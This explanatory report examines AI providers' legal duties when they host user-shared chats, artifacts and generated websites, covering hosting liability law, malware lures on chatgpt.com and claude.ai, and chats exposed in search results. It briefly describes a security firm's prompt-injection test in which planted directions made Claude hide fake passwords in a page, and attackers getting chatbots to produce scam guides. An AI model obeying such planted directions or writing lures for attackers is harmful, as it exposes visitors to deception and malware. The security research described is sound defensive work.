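# What AI Providers Owe When They Host Outputs That Users Share

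## How a chatbot's answer becomes a public web page, and what the law expects of hosts

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude normally answer in private, where no other user sees the exchange. Many of these services also have a button that puts a copy of the chat, or a picture or small program that the model made, at a web address that other people can open, usually on the company's own domain. The company's model produced the material, and its servers now deliver it to strangers. Hosting law grew up around firms such as web hosts, forums and auction sites, which only delivered content that their customers supplied.

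The difference matters when a published page harms someone. The page may contain a lie about a neighbour, a copied book chapter or a sexual image of a real person. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes how criminals used a fake outage notice on chatgpt.com and a fake installation guide on claude.ai to lead readers to malware. Someone has to decide whether to remove the page, how quickly, and who pays for the harm. Someone also has to protect users whose harmless pages draw false complaints. These decisions depend partly on how the page was shared, because "sharing" covers several different acts.

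### Sharing a conversation

A *shared conversation* is a copy of a chat that its user has published at a link anyone can open. In ChatGPT, the user selects Share, reviews a preview and creates the link. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the company stores a snapshot at an address that begins with chatgpt.com/share/. The snapshot does not include later messages unless the user updates the link. It omits the creator's name by default, and the link has no expiry date. A reader who continues the conversation gets a separate private copy in their own account, which remains even if the original user deletes the link.

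Claude's public sharing is slightly more restrictive. According to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, visitors need no account but can only read the chat, and the snapshot leaves out files the user attached, whereas images and uploaded files can appear in a shared ChatGPT conversation. Raw data that Claude fetched from connected tools also stays hidden, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. A link stops working as soon as the user turns it off, but Anthropic cannot remove screenshots or copies on archive sites. According to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*, the default is now an invitation that opens only for a named email address, rather than a public link. Business customers of both companies have more limited sharing options and cannot make a chat public from a company account.

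How many people find a public link depends on search engines. Anthropic gives each chat a long random address, publishes no directory of them and attaches a "noindex" instruction, which asks search engines to leave the page out of results. OpenAI also does not intend its shared pages to be indexed. These measures can fail. Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, reported shared Claude chats in Google's results in July 2026. Anthropic had also blocked Google's crawler from fetching the pages, so the crawler could not read the noindex instruction on them. Google can still list a blocked page's address if it has seen that address on another site. Anthropic sensibly advises users to treat a public link as public.

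### Publishing a working page

A *rendered artifact* is code or a document that a model has written and that the service displays as a working page. If someone asks Claude for a mortgage calculator, Claude writes the HTML and the script, and the user sees a working calculator. Anthropic stores the file and gives it an address on claude.ai, which only the user can open at first. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model may create such a private page without being asked, according to Anthropic's documentation. But the model apparently cannot make the page public. Pluto Security, a security firm, intercepted the publishing requests and found no setting that would let the model do so. A person has to take that step, which will matter in deciding who published the page.

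Anthropic's instructions are inconsistent about who can open a shared page. The Claude Code documentation describes a public link that needs no sign-in, while *Share artifacts* says viewers need a Claude account for everything except older artifacts that users publish from a chat. Shared pages also differ in whether search engines can list them. Pluto Security found that the ordinary public link carries an instruction that keeps it out of Google. The firm also found a separate "Publish" button on the free plan, which creates a page that search engines can list. A dialog first warns users that the page will be "potentially visible in search engine results". Google had listed several of these pages, including a political fact-check and an accounting case study.

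Working code is riskier to host than text. If a stranger's script ran directly on claude.ai, it might act through the account of any logged-in visitor. Browsers keep websites apart by domain, so the usual remedy is a second domain. Google (2023) described the classic arrangement, in which a company keeps its application on example.com and serves untrusted content from exampleusercontent.com, where malicious code cannot affect the main site. Anthropic does much the same with claudeusercontent.com. Its engineers, quoted in Willison's *How Anthropic built Artifacts*, said the purpose was to protect the user's main Claude session from malicious artifacts. The separation appears to work. Pluto Security built an artifact that tried five ways of sending data to an outside server, and the browser blocked all five.

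Google says a separate domain also helps against phishing because it visibly separates user material. Artifacts lose most of that benefit because the sandboxed page appears inside a frame on claude.ai, and the visitor's address bar still shows claude.ai. The sandbox also has no effect on false statements in the text.

Visitors instead see a label that reads "Content is user-generated and unverified." Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* treats this as the only vetting that public artifacts receive, and Pluto Security's tests support this. The firm swapped the contents of a page on its way to Anthropic, and Anthropic's server published the substitute unchanged. Anthropic forbids impersonation, fabricated records and deceptive forms, but the firm found those rules only in the instructions that Claude reads before writing, and such instructions sometimes fail. In a related test of behavior the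 rules don't cover, Pluto Security planted directions in a technical guide and got the model to hide made-up passwords in a published (still private) page in 10 of 85 attempts. The label's wording is also odd, since Claude generated the page at the user's request. On the fake outage notice that Maharaj found, a visitor's main clue was a pair of buttons, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT".

OpenAI hosts whole websites as well as single pages. According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, a paying user can describe a website, check a private preview, deploy it and then choose an audience, up to "Anyone on the internet". The site can have its own database and accept posts from visitors. Its standard address ends in chatgpt.site, a separate domain that still carries the product's name. In the *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026), OpenAI agrees to host the site but says "We are not the publisher"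 and makes the user "solely responsible" for the site, including visitors' posts. The user must also cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider sues over the site. OpenAI may remove any site for any reason, and may use the names and logos on a public site to promote that site.

Those terms govern the relationship between OpenAI and its customer. A stranger whom the site defames never agreed to them, so what OpenAI owes the stranger depends on the general law.

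### Galleries

In a *public gallery*, the provider displays users' generated items to everyone. Midjourney, an image generator, does this by default. Its *Keeping Your Creations Private* warns that any image or video may appear on the site's Explore page, even one made in direct messages with the company's bot on the chat service Discord. Only the Pro and Mega plans include a mode that hides a user's creations. According to Midjourney's *Website Overview*, Explore has Hot and Top views, and a For You view based mostly on a profile of the visitor's taste.

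Meta's Vibes feed shows a generated video only if the user posts it. Meta then shows the video in the feeds of two apps, on the user's profile and in search results, and other users can remix it. In both cases the provider decides who sees what, mostly by algorithm.

### Writing, storing, promoting

A provider can write an item, store it for the public, and may also promote it. An invented case shows how these three roles differ. A tenant asks a chatbot whether his landlord, Anna Keller, has a criminal record, and the model falsely answers that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019.

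While the chat stays private, only the tenant reads the accusation, and Keller will probably never hear of it. The provider's model wrote it in response to an honest question, so it is hard to blame the tenant for the falsehood. He would be more to blame if he had typed "write a news story about my landlord's fraud conviction", because he would have supplied the false claim himself. Most real cases probably fall somewhere between these two.

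Then the tenant presses Share and posts the link in a neighbourhood group. He has chosen to publish the accusation and is responsible for doing so. But each neighbour who clicks receives it from the provider's servers, under the provider's name, and the provider can cut off access immediately even if the tenant refuses to remove the page. The provider may not know about the accusation until Keller writes in, since no employee need have read the page.

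If the same text appears in a gallery and collects clicks, the ranking software moves it up, and people who had never heard of Keller read that she is a fraudster. The tenant did not choose these readers, and the company can no longer say that it only stored what he left there. It can still truthfully say that its software ranks text by clicks without assessing the content.

### Three ways to treat a host

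Legal systems have three basic models for these situations. The oldest is full responsibility as a *publisher*. A newspaper is legally responsible for what it prints, including a reader's letter, because its editors chose to print it. Keller would still have to prove that the statement harmed her reputation, and American law would usually also require some fault by the newspaper. European countries and the United States both apply this model to what a company writes itself.

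The European Union gives hosts a *conditional exemption* from liability for material that others wrote. A *hosting provider*, a service that stores information supplied by a user at that user's request, is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about. Once it knows, it has to act promptly or lose the exemption. The EU introduced the rule in 2000 and kept it in the Digital Services Act, its current law on online services. Busch, in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, points out that the older law only created exemptions and never said when a host *is* liable. A host that loses the exemption still wins if Keller has no claim against it under the ordinary law of the country concerned.

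The EU's Court of Justice also withholds the shield from a host whose "active role" gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. In a 2011 case about eBay, the court treated helping sellers promote their offers as an active role. But in 2021 it held that YouTube's automatic recommendations did not by themselves give YouTube the relevant knowledge. Those two decisions could support arguments either way about a ranked gallery, and neither concerned a host whose own model had written the content.

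The United States chose *broad immunity*. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects a service from most claims over what its users post, even after a complaint. Busch lists the exceptions as federal criminal law and certain intellectual property and sex trafficking claims. Under this rule, a forum would owe Keller nothing even if she wrote to it ten times about a user's post. American copyright law instead follows the conditional model. Section 230 immunity covers only information that someone else provided, and it is unclear whether a sentence composed by the host's own chatbot qualifies.

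In America, the push to protect hosts came from a lawsuit. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as a publisher because it screened its message boards for offensive posts. Four years earlier another court had been more lenient with CompuServe, a rival that did not review what appeared on its service. A company that tried to screen out offensive posts therefore ran more legal risk than one that did not, and Congress wrote Section 230 to reverse this. European lawmakers had a more commercial concern. They worried that courts in different countries would hold hosts to different standards and so hinder online trade across borders.

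A host earns almost nothing from any single post but could be ruined by a lawsuit over it. If the host is liable for every post, its safest course is to delete whatever anyone might object to. This leads to *over-removal*, the removal of content that is lawful and within the host's own rules.

This reasoning only partly fits AI providers. A forum cannot read every post before it appears, but an AI company's model produces every sentence of its answers. The company already instructs the model on what to refuse, so it can prevent harm in ways a forum cannot. Still, the company does not know that a sentence is false just because its model produced it. Nobody there has heard of Anna Keller, and the volume of text is no smaller than a forum's. The company also has the same incentive to delete too much.

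### When somebody complains

Under the conditional model, a host's liability depends mostly on *actual knowledge*, which means awareness of specific illegal content. A provider's general awareness that some shared chats contain lies does not count. The provider usually gains actual knowledge from a precise notice. In *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites*, for instance, OpenAI asks people who report a site to give its full address and enough detail to identify the problem. *Notice and action* is a procedure that lets anyone report content and requires the host to decide on the report. EU law relies on such reports partly because it forbids states to impose *general monitoring*, a duty on hosts to check everything that users store.

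Suppose the tenant shares the chat on 1 March, Keller discovers it on 20 March and reports it that day, and the provider disables the link on 22 March. The *takedown delay*, from publication to removal, is 21 days, and the *response time*, from notice to action, is two days. A company can report a short response time even if harmful pages stay up for weeks because the victims are slow to find them. A legal deadline that starts with the notice shortens only the response time.

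If the conviction were real and Keller still reported the page as a lie, her report would be an *abusive notice*, a complaint that its sender knows to be false or uses to suppress lawful content. A provider that can't check court records may well believe her, and disabling the link would be over-removal. The tenant could respond with a *counter-notice*, a formal objection that can lead the provider to restore the item. For ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI includes an appeal link in the email that tells the owner about a removal.

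## Malware pages on chatgpt.com and claude.ai

Since late 2025, security companies have found pages on chatgpt.com, grok.com and claude.ai that trick visitors into infecting their own computers. Most use a technique called ClickFix, in which the page persuades the visitor to copy a command and paste it into the command line, for example by promising to free up disk space. The command downloads malware, and the computer's usual checks on downloaded programs do not apply because the visitor ran the command personally.

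A provider that learns of a malware page has little to weigh in deciding whether to remove it, because nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping it up. Finding the pages and keeping up with their replacements is harder.

### Help guides that were real chats

In late 2025, people who searched Google for "chatgpt atlas", OpenAI's new web browser, could see a sponsored link to chatgpt.com. As Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes, the link opened a shared conversation that contained a short, neatly formatted installation guide. The attackers had prompted ChatGPT until it wrote the guide they wanted and then cleaned up the earlier exchanges. A line above the chat read "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". The line was accurate but a weak warning, because it also showed that ChatGPT had taken part. Anyone who followed the guide installed AMOS, an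 *infostealer*, malware that copies saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker.

On 5 December 2025 the security firm Huntress investigated another AMOS infection. The Mac's owner had searched for "Clear disk space on macOS", and two of the top results were shared conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with xAI's chatbot Grok. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the owner read the ChatGPT conversation, which had numbered steps and assurances that the clean-up was safe, and ran the command it gave. The malware asked for the Mac's password and used it to take full control of the machine. Huntress found the same instructions on both sites and got similar results when it reworded the search.

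In other cases the AI company's model wrote almost none of the text. Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026) examined fake Claude installation guides from May 2026 and concluded that the attackers had apparently given Claude the finished text and had it repeat the text. This gave them a page that looked like a chat and had a claude.ai address.

Moonlock then tried to make such a page itself. Its testers opened an account with only an email address, named it "Apple Support" and had Claude reproduce one of the lures. Claude recognized the scam and added a "Scam Warning" at the end of the chat, but when the testers pressed Share, they still got a working public link.

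### A Claude artifact with 21,000 visits

In February 2026 attackers published a Claude artifact that posed as installation instructions for Homebrew, a tool that Mac programmers use to install other software. They advertised it on Google to people who searched for phrases like "brew macos". AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* explains that the page was convincing because Homebrew's real instructions also ask the reader to paste a command, and the fake command looked much the same.

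The artifact page had a built-in visit counter, so this is one of the few cases with a figure for total visits. The counter showed around 10,000 visits on 11 February, when AdGuard, which sells an ad blocker, began watching the page. It showed roughly 21,000 by the time Anthropic removed the page, so about half the visits came after AdGuard had found it. AdGuard could not tell how many visitors ran the command.

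AdGuard also criticized the design, arguing that user-made pages on the main claude.ai address inherit Anthropic's reputation, and that the "unverified" label was in small print and did not appear on a phone. Two days after AdGuard began watching, it saw the attackers use the same trick on Evernote, a note-taking service that also lets users publish pages.

### Many links, few visits each

Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows one campaign from 8 April to 14 June 2026. The attackers first used fake download pages for Claude, ChatGPT's programming tool Codex and other software, hosted on GitLab Pages, a free service for publishing simple websites. On 6 May they began to use shared Claude chats made to look as if they came from Apple's support staff, and from 21 May Trend Micro saw only these chats. The chats led to MacSync, another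 infostealer.

From 6 to 14 May, Trend Micro saw at least 45 share links and 289 visits, or about 6.4 visits per link. From 21 May to 14 June it saw at least 61 links and 337 visits, or about 5.5 per link. One link drew 55 visits, so the others averaged closer to five.

These figures include only what Trend Micro's own monitoring recorded, so the true totals are surely higher, perhaps by a lot. A single Homebrew artifact had 21,000 visits by its own counter. In its summary, Trend Micro also reports more than 2,000 victims across the whole campaign, but that number is based on visits, and many visitors probably left without running anything.

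The number of links is more informative than the number of visits. Anthropic may have been disabling the chats quickly, forcing the attackers to keep replacing them, or the attackers may have spread their advertising over many links so that losing one would matter little. Trend Micro does not report how long any link lasted. Moonlock reports that, during the same weeks, a similar Claude chat was still online five days after a security engineer publicly exposed it on 10 May, although the ads for it had apparently stopped.

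In both cases, removing one address at a time does little, because attackers can create a new shared chat in a few minutes for free. If they move on from a link after a handful of victims, a complaint about it will often arrive too late. A complaint also covers only the address it names, so under the conditional model the provider gains actual knowledge of that page but not of the sixty others with the same text.

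Outsiders can't easily find the other sixty pages because shared chats have no public directory, and a researcher sees only the links that happen to appear in ads. Anthropic holds all the pages and could search them for copies of a lure that someone has already reported. Banning the accounts helps less because opening a new one takes only an email address.

Trend Micro recommended that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain typed commands or download instructions and also receive visitors from paid ads. Honest programming chats are full of commands, so a filter based on commands alone would wrongly remove many of them, but few honest users pay to advertise a chat. Anthropic could probably detect visits from ads, because the visits that Trend Micro recorded arrived with Google's advertising tags in the address. Attackers might learn to strip the tags, though this would take more work.

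### Pages that imitated ChatGPT itself

The fake outage notice on chatgpt.com, which Maharaj found for the browser security company Push Security in May 2026, did not look like a chat. Visitors reached it after searching for "chatgpt", "chatgpt free" or misspellings such as "chatgot". The notice claimed that heavy traffic had taken the site down and offered a desktop app instead. The download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on a site the attackers controlled.

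This design is harder for a host to catch than a chat containing a malicious command. The page on chatgpt.com contained a false outage notice and a link, but no malware. Maharaj also found that the attackers' site showed its fake download page only to ordinary browsers and showed automated scanners a harmless page about a virtual reality company. So if OpenAI had automatically checked the link, it might well have found nothing wrong. A person who looked at the notice would have recognized the deception immediately, since OpenAI does not announce outages through a user's shared page.

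OpenAI had received a warning about this kind of page. For the security company Eye Security, Tas (2026, *From Helper to Adversary*) tested ChatGPT's canvas feature, which displays code as a working page. He built a fake login form, but ChatGPT asked visitors for permission before the form could send anything out, and he thought most would refuse. A page disguised as a staff survey with an "I'm not a robot" check worked. He reported this through OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but OpenAI ruled it out of scope because it concerned phishing, not a technical vulnerability.

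That is a defensible decision about who should get a bounty. But the report described a real weakness, and Tas mentions no other response from the company. Four months later, Push Security found criminals using a rendered page on chatgpt.com. A general warning like this probably does not give a host actual knowledge.

Tas's comparison with other services suggests that a simple change, a more prominent warning, might have helped. To continue to a page shared from Google's Gemini, visitors had to dismiss a pop-up stating that another person had made it. ChatGPT had only a small note at the top. Claude refused to build the malicious version when Tas asked, though he thought a persistent attacker might get around this. Tas did not test the warnings on real users, so his belief that Gemini's pop-up would deter most of them is a guess, though a sensible one.

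Attackers used the outage story again in September 2026. *Malicious Use of ChatGPT Links to Distribute NetSupport RAT* (2026), a news aggregator entry and so a fairly weak source, describes another shared link on chatgpt.com with the same excuse about high traffic. The same month, Huntress found a variant built as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with fixed instructions and publishes for others. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the attackers called it "Plus 5.6" and advertised it to people who searched Google for "chatgpt". It displayed a notice about limited availability and directed visitors to a "backup domain", where a fake security check asked them to paste a command. Huntress linked at least 40 infections to the campaign.

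A shared conversation is a stored copy, but Palmer describes the custom GPT as interacting with its victims, so OpenAI's model was apparently generating the lie anew for each visitor, on the attackers' instructions. This difference bears on OpenAI's responsibility, because it is hard to describe what the model did as merely storing what a customer wrote.

### The fake Claude download page

On 21 and 22 July 2026, people who searched Bing for the Claude desktop app saw several malicious ads. One of them led to the real claude.ai, where an artifact imitated Anthropic's download page. The artifact's button sent visitors to the attackers' servers to download a program containing SectopRAT, malware that gives attackers remote access to a computer and steals passwords and card details. IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) reports that, within those two days, the artifact received more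 than 7,100 views and at least 29 organizations were compromised.

The 29 are organizations whose computers Huntress was monitoring. TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* notes that there may be other victims outside the firm's view. These figures can't be used to calculate an infection rate, because the views come from everyone and the infections only from Huntress's customers. This is still the strongest evidence that such pages cause serious harm, because a security firm watched the malware install itself on its customers' machines, while the other campaigns have mostly produced counts of clicks.

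Removing the artifact did not end the attack. Huntress continued to see infections from the same download site through August. Anthropic does not control that site, and the artifact was one of several ways to reach it.

### The part played by search ads

Almost all of these lures relied on search advertising. Keeping shared pages out of ordinary search results does not stop an advertiser, who gives Google the link directly. The ad displays the real domain, so the usual advice to check the address before clicking does not help. Ads also let attackers choose their victims. Someone who searches for "brew install" almost certainly has a Mac, expects to paste a command and may have the passwords to a company's systems.

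Huntress wrote that the December 2025 chats reached people searching Google through "SEO poisoning", the manipulation of Google's ordinary rankings, whereas *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (Malwarebytes, 2025) attributed them to paid ads. Malwarebytes is probably right about at least some of them, because Huntress itself wrote that the links appeared above the organic results, where Google usually puts ads. If the attackers had only manipulated the rankings, keeping shared chats out of Google's ordinary results would have stopped them.

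Google and Microsoft therefore share the responsibility, because they sold the ad placements and could refuse ads that lead to a stranger's shared chat. Trend Micro suggested roughly this to Google. Such a rule would inconvenience almost nobody. AdGuard blamed both Google's weak ad review and Anthropic's slow moderation, and noted that the ads came from a Google-verified publisher.

The ads also make complaints harder to investigate. Maharaj's team struggled to reproduce the ads for the fake outage page, probably because the attackers limited them to certain places or times. An OpenAI employee retracing a victim's steps might see no ad and conclude that the problem had gone away.

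### What the providers did

The published record of the companies' responses is thin. It comes almost entirely from the security firms that found the pages.

| Lure | Notice to the provider | Removal | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Grok help guides, late 2025 | Kaspersky and Huntress mention none | No information | More shared-chat lures in 2026 |
| Homebrew artifact, February 2026 | From AdGuard, on discovery | 16 hours after the notice | A second page, with about 4,300 visits, still online when AdGuard wrote |
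| Shared Claude chats, May and June 2026 | From Trend Micro, date not given | Anthropic disabled the chats and banned the accounts, dates not given | Anthropic promised further measures |
| Fake outage page, May 2026 | Maharaj mentions none | Campaign still live on 29 May | Same excuse on another link in September |
| Claude download artifact, July 2026 | From Huntress, time not given | 22 July | More infections from the same download site |
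| Custom GPT, September 2026 | From Huntress, date not given | Gone by 25 September | Palmer reports a successor already online |

Only AdGuard published the time from notice to removal, which was sixteen hours. That is quick compared with many complaint systems but slow for a page drawing thousands of visits a day. In every case where a firm says it notified Anthropic or OpenAI, the company removed the reported page, and the attackers then published something else.

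Anthropic's "additional abuse mitigations" for shared chats could be the most important response, since they might stop new lures and not only remove old ones. Trend Micro does not say what they are or when they would take effect. It is also hard to tell whether they have worked, because the July attack used an artifact, which is a different feature. TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide* reported another lure on a shared Claude chat on 9 August, but the attack may have happened months earlier.

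OpenAI's position is even less clear. eWEEK's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* (2026) found no indication that anyone had breached OpenAI's systems. The other attacks showed no sign of a breach either. The attackers used the sharing features as any customer could.

### Hosts that are not chatbots

Criminals have long used free hosting this way, and the older hosts have not always done better. Kaspersky lists earlier cases on Dropbox, Google Docs and GitHub. Maharaj mentions a phishing operation that ran for four years, partly on more than 100 GitHub Pages domains, before anyone documented it publicly, so 16 hours compares well.

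The attackers' move from GitLab Pages to claude.ai made their pages harder to detect and block. GitLab serves customers' uploaded files from gitlab.io, a separate domain from the one where customers log in. The attackers had to invent addresses there that sounded like Claude or Codex. A careful visitor could notice that the address didn't belong to Anthropic or OpenAI, and a security filter could block each address by name. Neither defense worked on claude.ai, because the address was genuine and no business that uses Claude could block it. SC Media's *ClickFix campaigns target macOS users via MacSync infostealer* describes a similar move from a fake Atlas download on Google Sites, Google's website builder, to shared ChatGPT conversations.

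The move's success is less certain than Trend Micro implies by calling it an escalation. Trend Micro's count of daily visits fell from about 68 in the GitLab period to about 32 in early May and about 13 after 21 May. Visits per address also fell, from roughly 20 to about six. The attackers may have bought fewer ads, or Trend Micro may see less of the traffic to a site as widely trusted as claude.ai.

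Lovable resembles the chatbots more closely because it both builds a website from a written description and hosts the result. In 2025 the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were using it to make phishing pages. But a fake bank login on Lovable's domain has the wrong name in its address, while a fake Claude download page on claude.ai is on the domain the victim was looking for. Anthropic and OpenAI could take this advantage away from attackers without reviewing any pages, by moving everything users publish to a separate domain with a clearly different name. OpenAI's chatgpt.site only partly solves the problem, because a hurried visitor could easily mistake it for an official address.

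## Private conversations in search results, and the data protection duties of a host

Unlike the criminals who built the malware pages, many ordinary users did not understand what a Share button does. Between June 2025 and July 2026, strangers found large numbers of chats from Meta AI, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, many of which their owners had apparently meant to show only to a friend or to nobody. No attacker was involved, and the companies' systems mostly worked as designed.

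### Four share buttons

Meta's AI app opened on a public feed of other people's conversations. In June 2025 users were posting text chats, audio clips and images there, "seemingly by accident", according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, reproduced the sharing screen as it looked that August and thought it was clear, though he noted that Meta might have rewritten it recently. The "Post to feed" option came with a line explaining that anyone could see the post, and "Share a link" was for specific people. Google could also index the posts, and Meta still allowed this in August, according to Nolan (2025) in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*. Neither writer gives a count.

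To make a shared ChatGPT conversation searchable, users had to create a link and then tick a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the words "Allows it to be shown in web searches" underneath. Fast Company still found nearly 4,500 shared chats on Google, according to The Washington Times (2025). 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes how a researcher then collected nearly 100,000, including what appeared to be confidential contracts. OpenAI removed the checkbox on 31 July 2025 but kept the ordinary share link. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, conceded that the checkbox gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* adds that the company was working to remove the chats from search engines.

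Many people may have ticked ChatGPT's "discoverable" box without understanding it. Willison argues that the word is jargon, and that to understand the option a user had to know how secret links work, what a search index is and that ChatGPT could choose what went into it. People also click through dialogs without reading them. His best point is that almost nobody wants their chats on Google, so a sensible user could conclude that the box must mean something else. Some users surely did want publicity, since the 100,000 exposed pages included many requests for LinkedIn posts. The number of people who shared their chats publicly by mistake is therefore unknown.

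Grok had no such box and no warning. When a user pressed Share, xAI published a link to the chat on Grok's website and left it open to search engines. In August 2025 Forbes counted more than 370,000 Grok chats on Google. *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reports that the BBC's own search found nearly 300,000. The chats included medical questions, at least one password and instructions for making an illegal drug. Forbes contacted two of the users, and neither knew that their chats were public. A few weeks earlier Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had used OpenAI's embarrassment to advertise Grok. Neither Nolan nor the BBC reported any fix by xAI.

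In September 2025 Forbes found just under 600 shared Claude chats on Google. Anthropic replied that users had posted the links online themselves and that it blocked search engines from crawling its site, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. On 25 July 2026 a Reddit user pointed out that a Google search limited to Claude's share addresses again returned a long list. TechSpot reported at least 200 conversations, while The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* reported thousands. Anthropic's sharing dialog had told users that "anyone with the link" could view the chat and had not mentioned search engines.

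By Monday the chats had disappeared from Google, although they stayed longer on Bing and Brave. Anyone who had kept a link could still open it. Artifacts took longer to disappear from search results. Axios could still find them on Google that Monday, including business plans and a clinical trial plan. The law firm Mishcon de Reya still got a list of results on 19 August (*Think before you link*, 2026). Some of these pages may have been searchable by design, since the free plan's "Publish" dialog warned of this.

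Anthropic did not call the incident a failure. A spokeswoman said that a user who shares a conversation is "making that content publicly accessible". In June 2026 Anthropic's instructions described only one way to share a chat publicly, a link, and did not mention search engines. By December they explained indexing at length, and Anthropic had made an invitation to a named email address the default way to share. The incident probably prompted these changes.

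The counts suggest that defaults matter a great deal. Grok, the service that gave users no choice, had far fewer users than ChatGPT in 2025, yet more than three times as many of its chats turned up. Anthropic published no directory of links and tried to block crawlers, and reporters mostly found hundreds of chats. This is rough evidence, because the searchers used different methods and nobody outside the companies knows how many chats users shared in total. A good default also has limits, since the ChatGPT users whose chats turned up had apparently all ticked an empty box.

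Removing shared conversations from Google did not remove archived copies. OpenAI had nearly 50,000 conversations removed from Google's index, but AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) describes 110,000 still readable in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a later search found more than 130,000 chats there from several chatbots, including Claude and Grok.

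### Why blocking Google did not hide the pages

A search engine finds pages with a crawler, a program that follows links from pages it has already found. The address of a shared chat is too long and random to guess, so the crawler has to find a link to it, perhaps in a forum post or, in Grok's case, on the provider's own website. A link sent in a private message will not reach Google unless a recipient posts it.

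People often confuse two controls that site owners have over search engines, *robots.txt* and *noindex*. *Robots.txt* is a file that tells crawlers which addresses they should not open. If a forum post links to a blocked page, Google may still list the address, perhaps with the words of the link, but without a description. Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* warns site owners not to use the file to hide pages. A *noindex* instruction does keep a page out of the results, but only if robots.txt lets the crawler open the page and read it.

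When Southern checked Claude's shared chats on 27 July 2026, they had both a noindex instruction and a block on crawling. The Decoder and The Next Web's *Anthropic says your leaked Claude chats are working as intended* had reported that the pages had no noindex instruction. Both accounts could be right, because Southern could not tell whether Anthropic had added the instruction only after the story broke. Anthropic would have to lift the block so that Google could read the instruction and drop the chats. Even then, according to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, the crawler may take months to return to an obscure page. The chats vanished from search results within about two days, so Anthropic probably asked Google directly to remove them.

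Google had probably not read the text of a blocked chat, so someone searching for their own name would have been unlikely to find it. But anyone who listed all of Claude's share addresses could browse through them. Artifacts had no such block, and The Decoder could search them by keyword.

Requiring a login is a stronger protection. Google recommends it for private files, and it blocks even crawlers that ignore instructions. Anthropic's email invitations require a login.

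In 2025 Anthropic defended itself by pointing out that it blocked Google's crawler, but Google's instructions explain why that is not enough. *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, thought the company should have foreseen the risk. That seems fair, at least for the second episode, because Anthropic had some warning by then.

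### The user and the person in the chat

The exposed Claude pages included a medical report on a named patient, clinical trial results that listed patients by name, and documents with the names and phone numbers of primary school children. In one chat, a user had revealed the keys to their own cryptocurrency wallet. The exposure harmed both the wallet owner, who misunderstood a setting, and the patient, who had no control over that setting and may not know the chat exists.

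The distinction weakens Anthropic's defence. Anthropic can reasonably tell the wallet owner that he pressed Share, although he can answer that nobody mentioned Google. It cannot say this to the patient, who did not share the chat. The user can also open a list of shared chats and switch each one off, while the patient would have to find the page and then persuade the user or the company to act. Notice and action depends on somebody finding the page and reporting it, and whoever finds a chat with an unlisted address will often be a stranger with no reason to complain.

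The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Norway also applies, gives both people some protection. It covers *personal data*, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and places most duties on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to use the data. A *processor* handles data only on a controller's instructions and has lighter duties.

For the user, the most relevant rule is Article 25, on data protection by default. A controller must set its defaults so that personal data do not reach an unlimited audience unless the individual acts to allow it. xAI had the weakest position under this rule, because the click that let a Grok user send a chat to a friend also made the chat searchable. OpenAI can point to its checkbox, which was unticked by default. Anthropic falls in between. Its users chose a public link, but a person who reads "anyone with the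 link" may reasonably picture only the few people who receive it. Mishcon de Reya makes the same point about users' expectations.

Article 25 may also help the patient. "The individual" in that rule most naturally means the person the data describe, and the patient did nothing to allow the publication.

Users can also take on legal duties without knowing it when a chat they shared appears in search results. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activity, so it does not apply to a woman who sends her brother a chat about their sister's illness. In 2003 the Court of Justice held, under an earlier law, that this exception does not cover publishing personal information on the open internet. If her link turns up on Google, she may have legal duties to her sister. The provider cannot use the exception in either case.

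### A false advertisement in Romania

The patient's claim against the provider depends largely on whether the provider is a controller of what its users publish. The most important decision on this question does not involve AI. On 1 August 2018 someone placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classified advertising site, saying that a certain woman offered sexual services. It included her photographs and phone number, all without her consent, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025). She complained to the site's owner, Russmedia Digital, which removed the advertisement within an hour, but other websites had already copied it and it stayed up there, according to PwC's *ECJ*.

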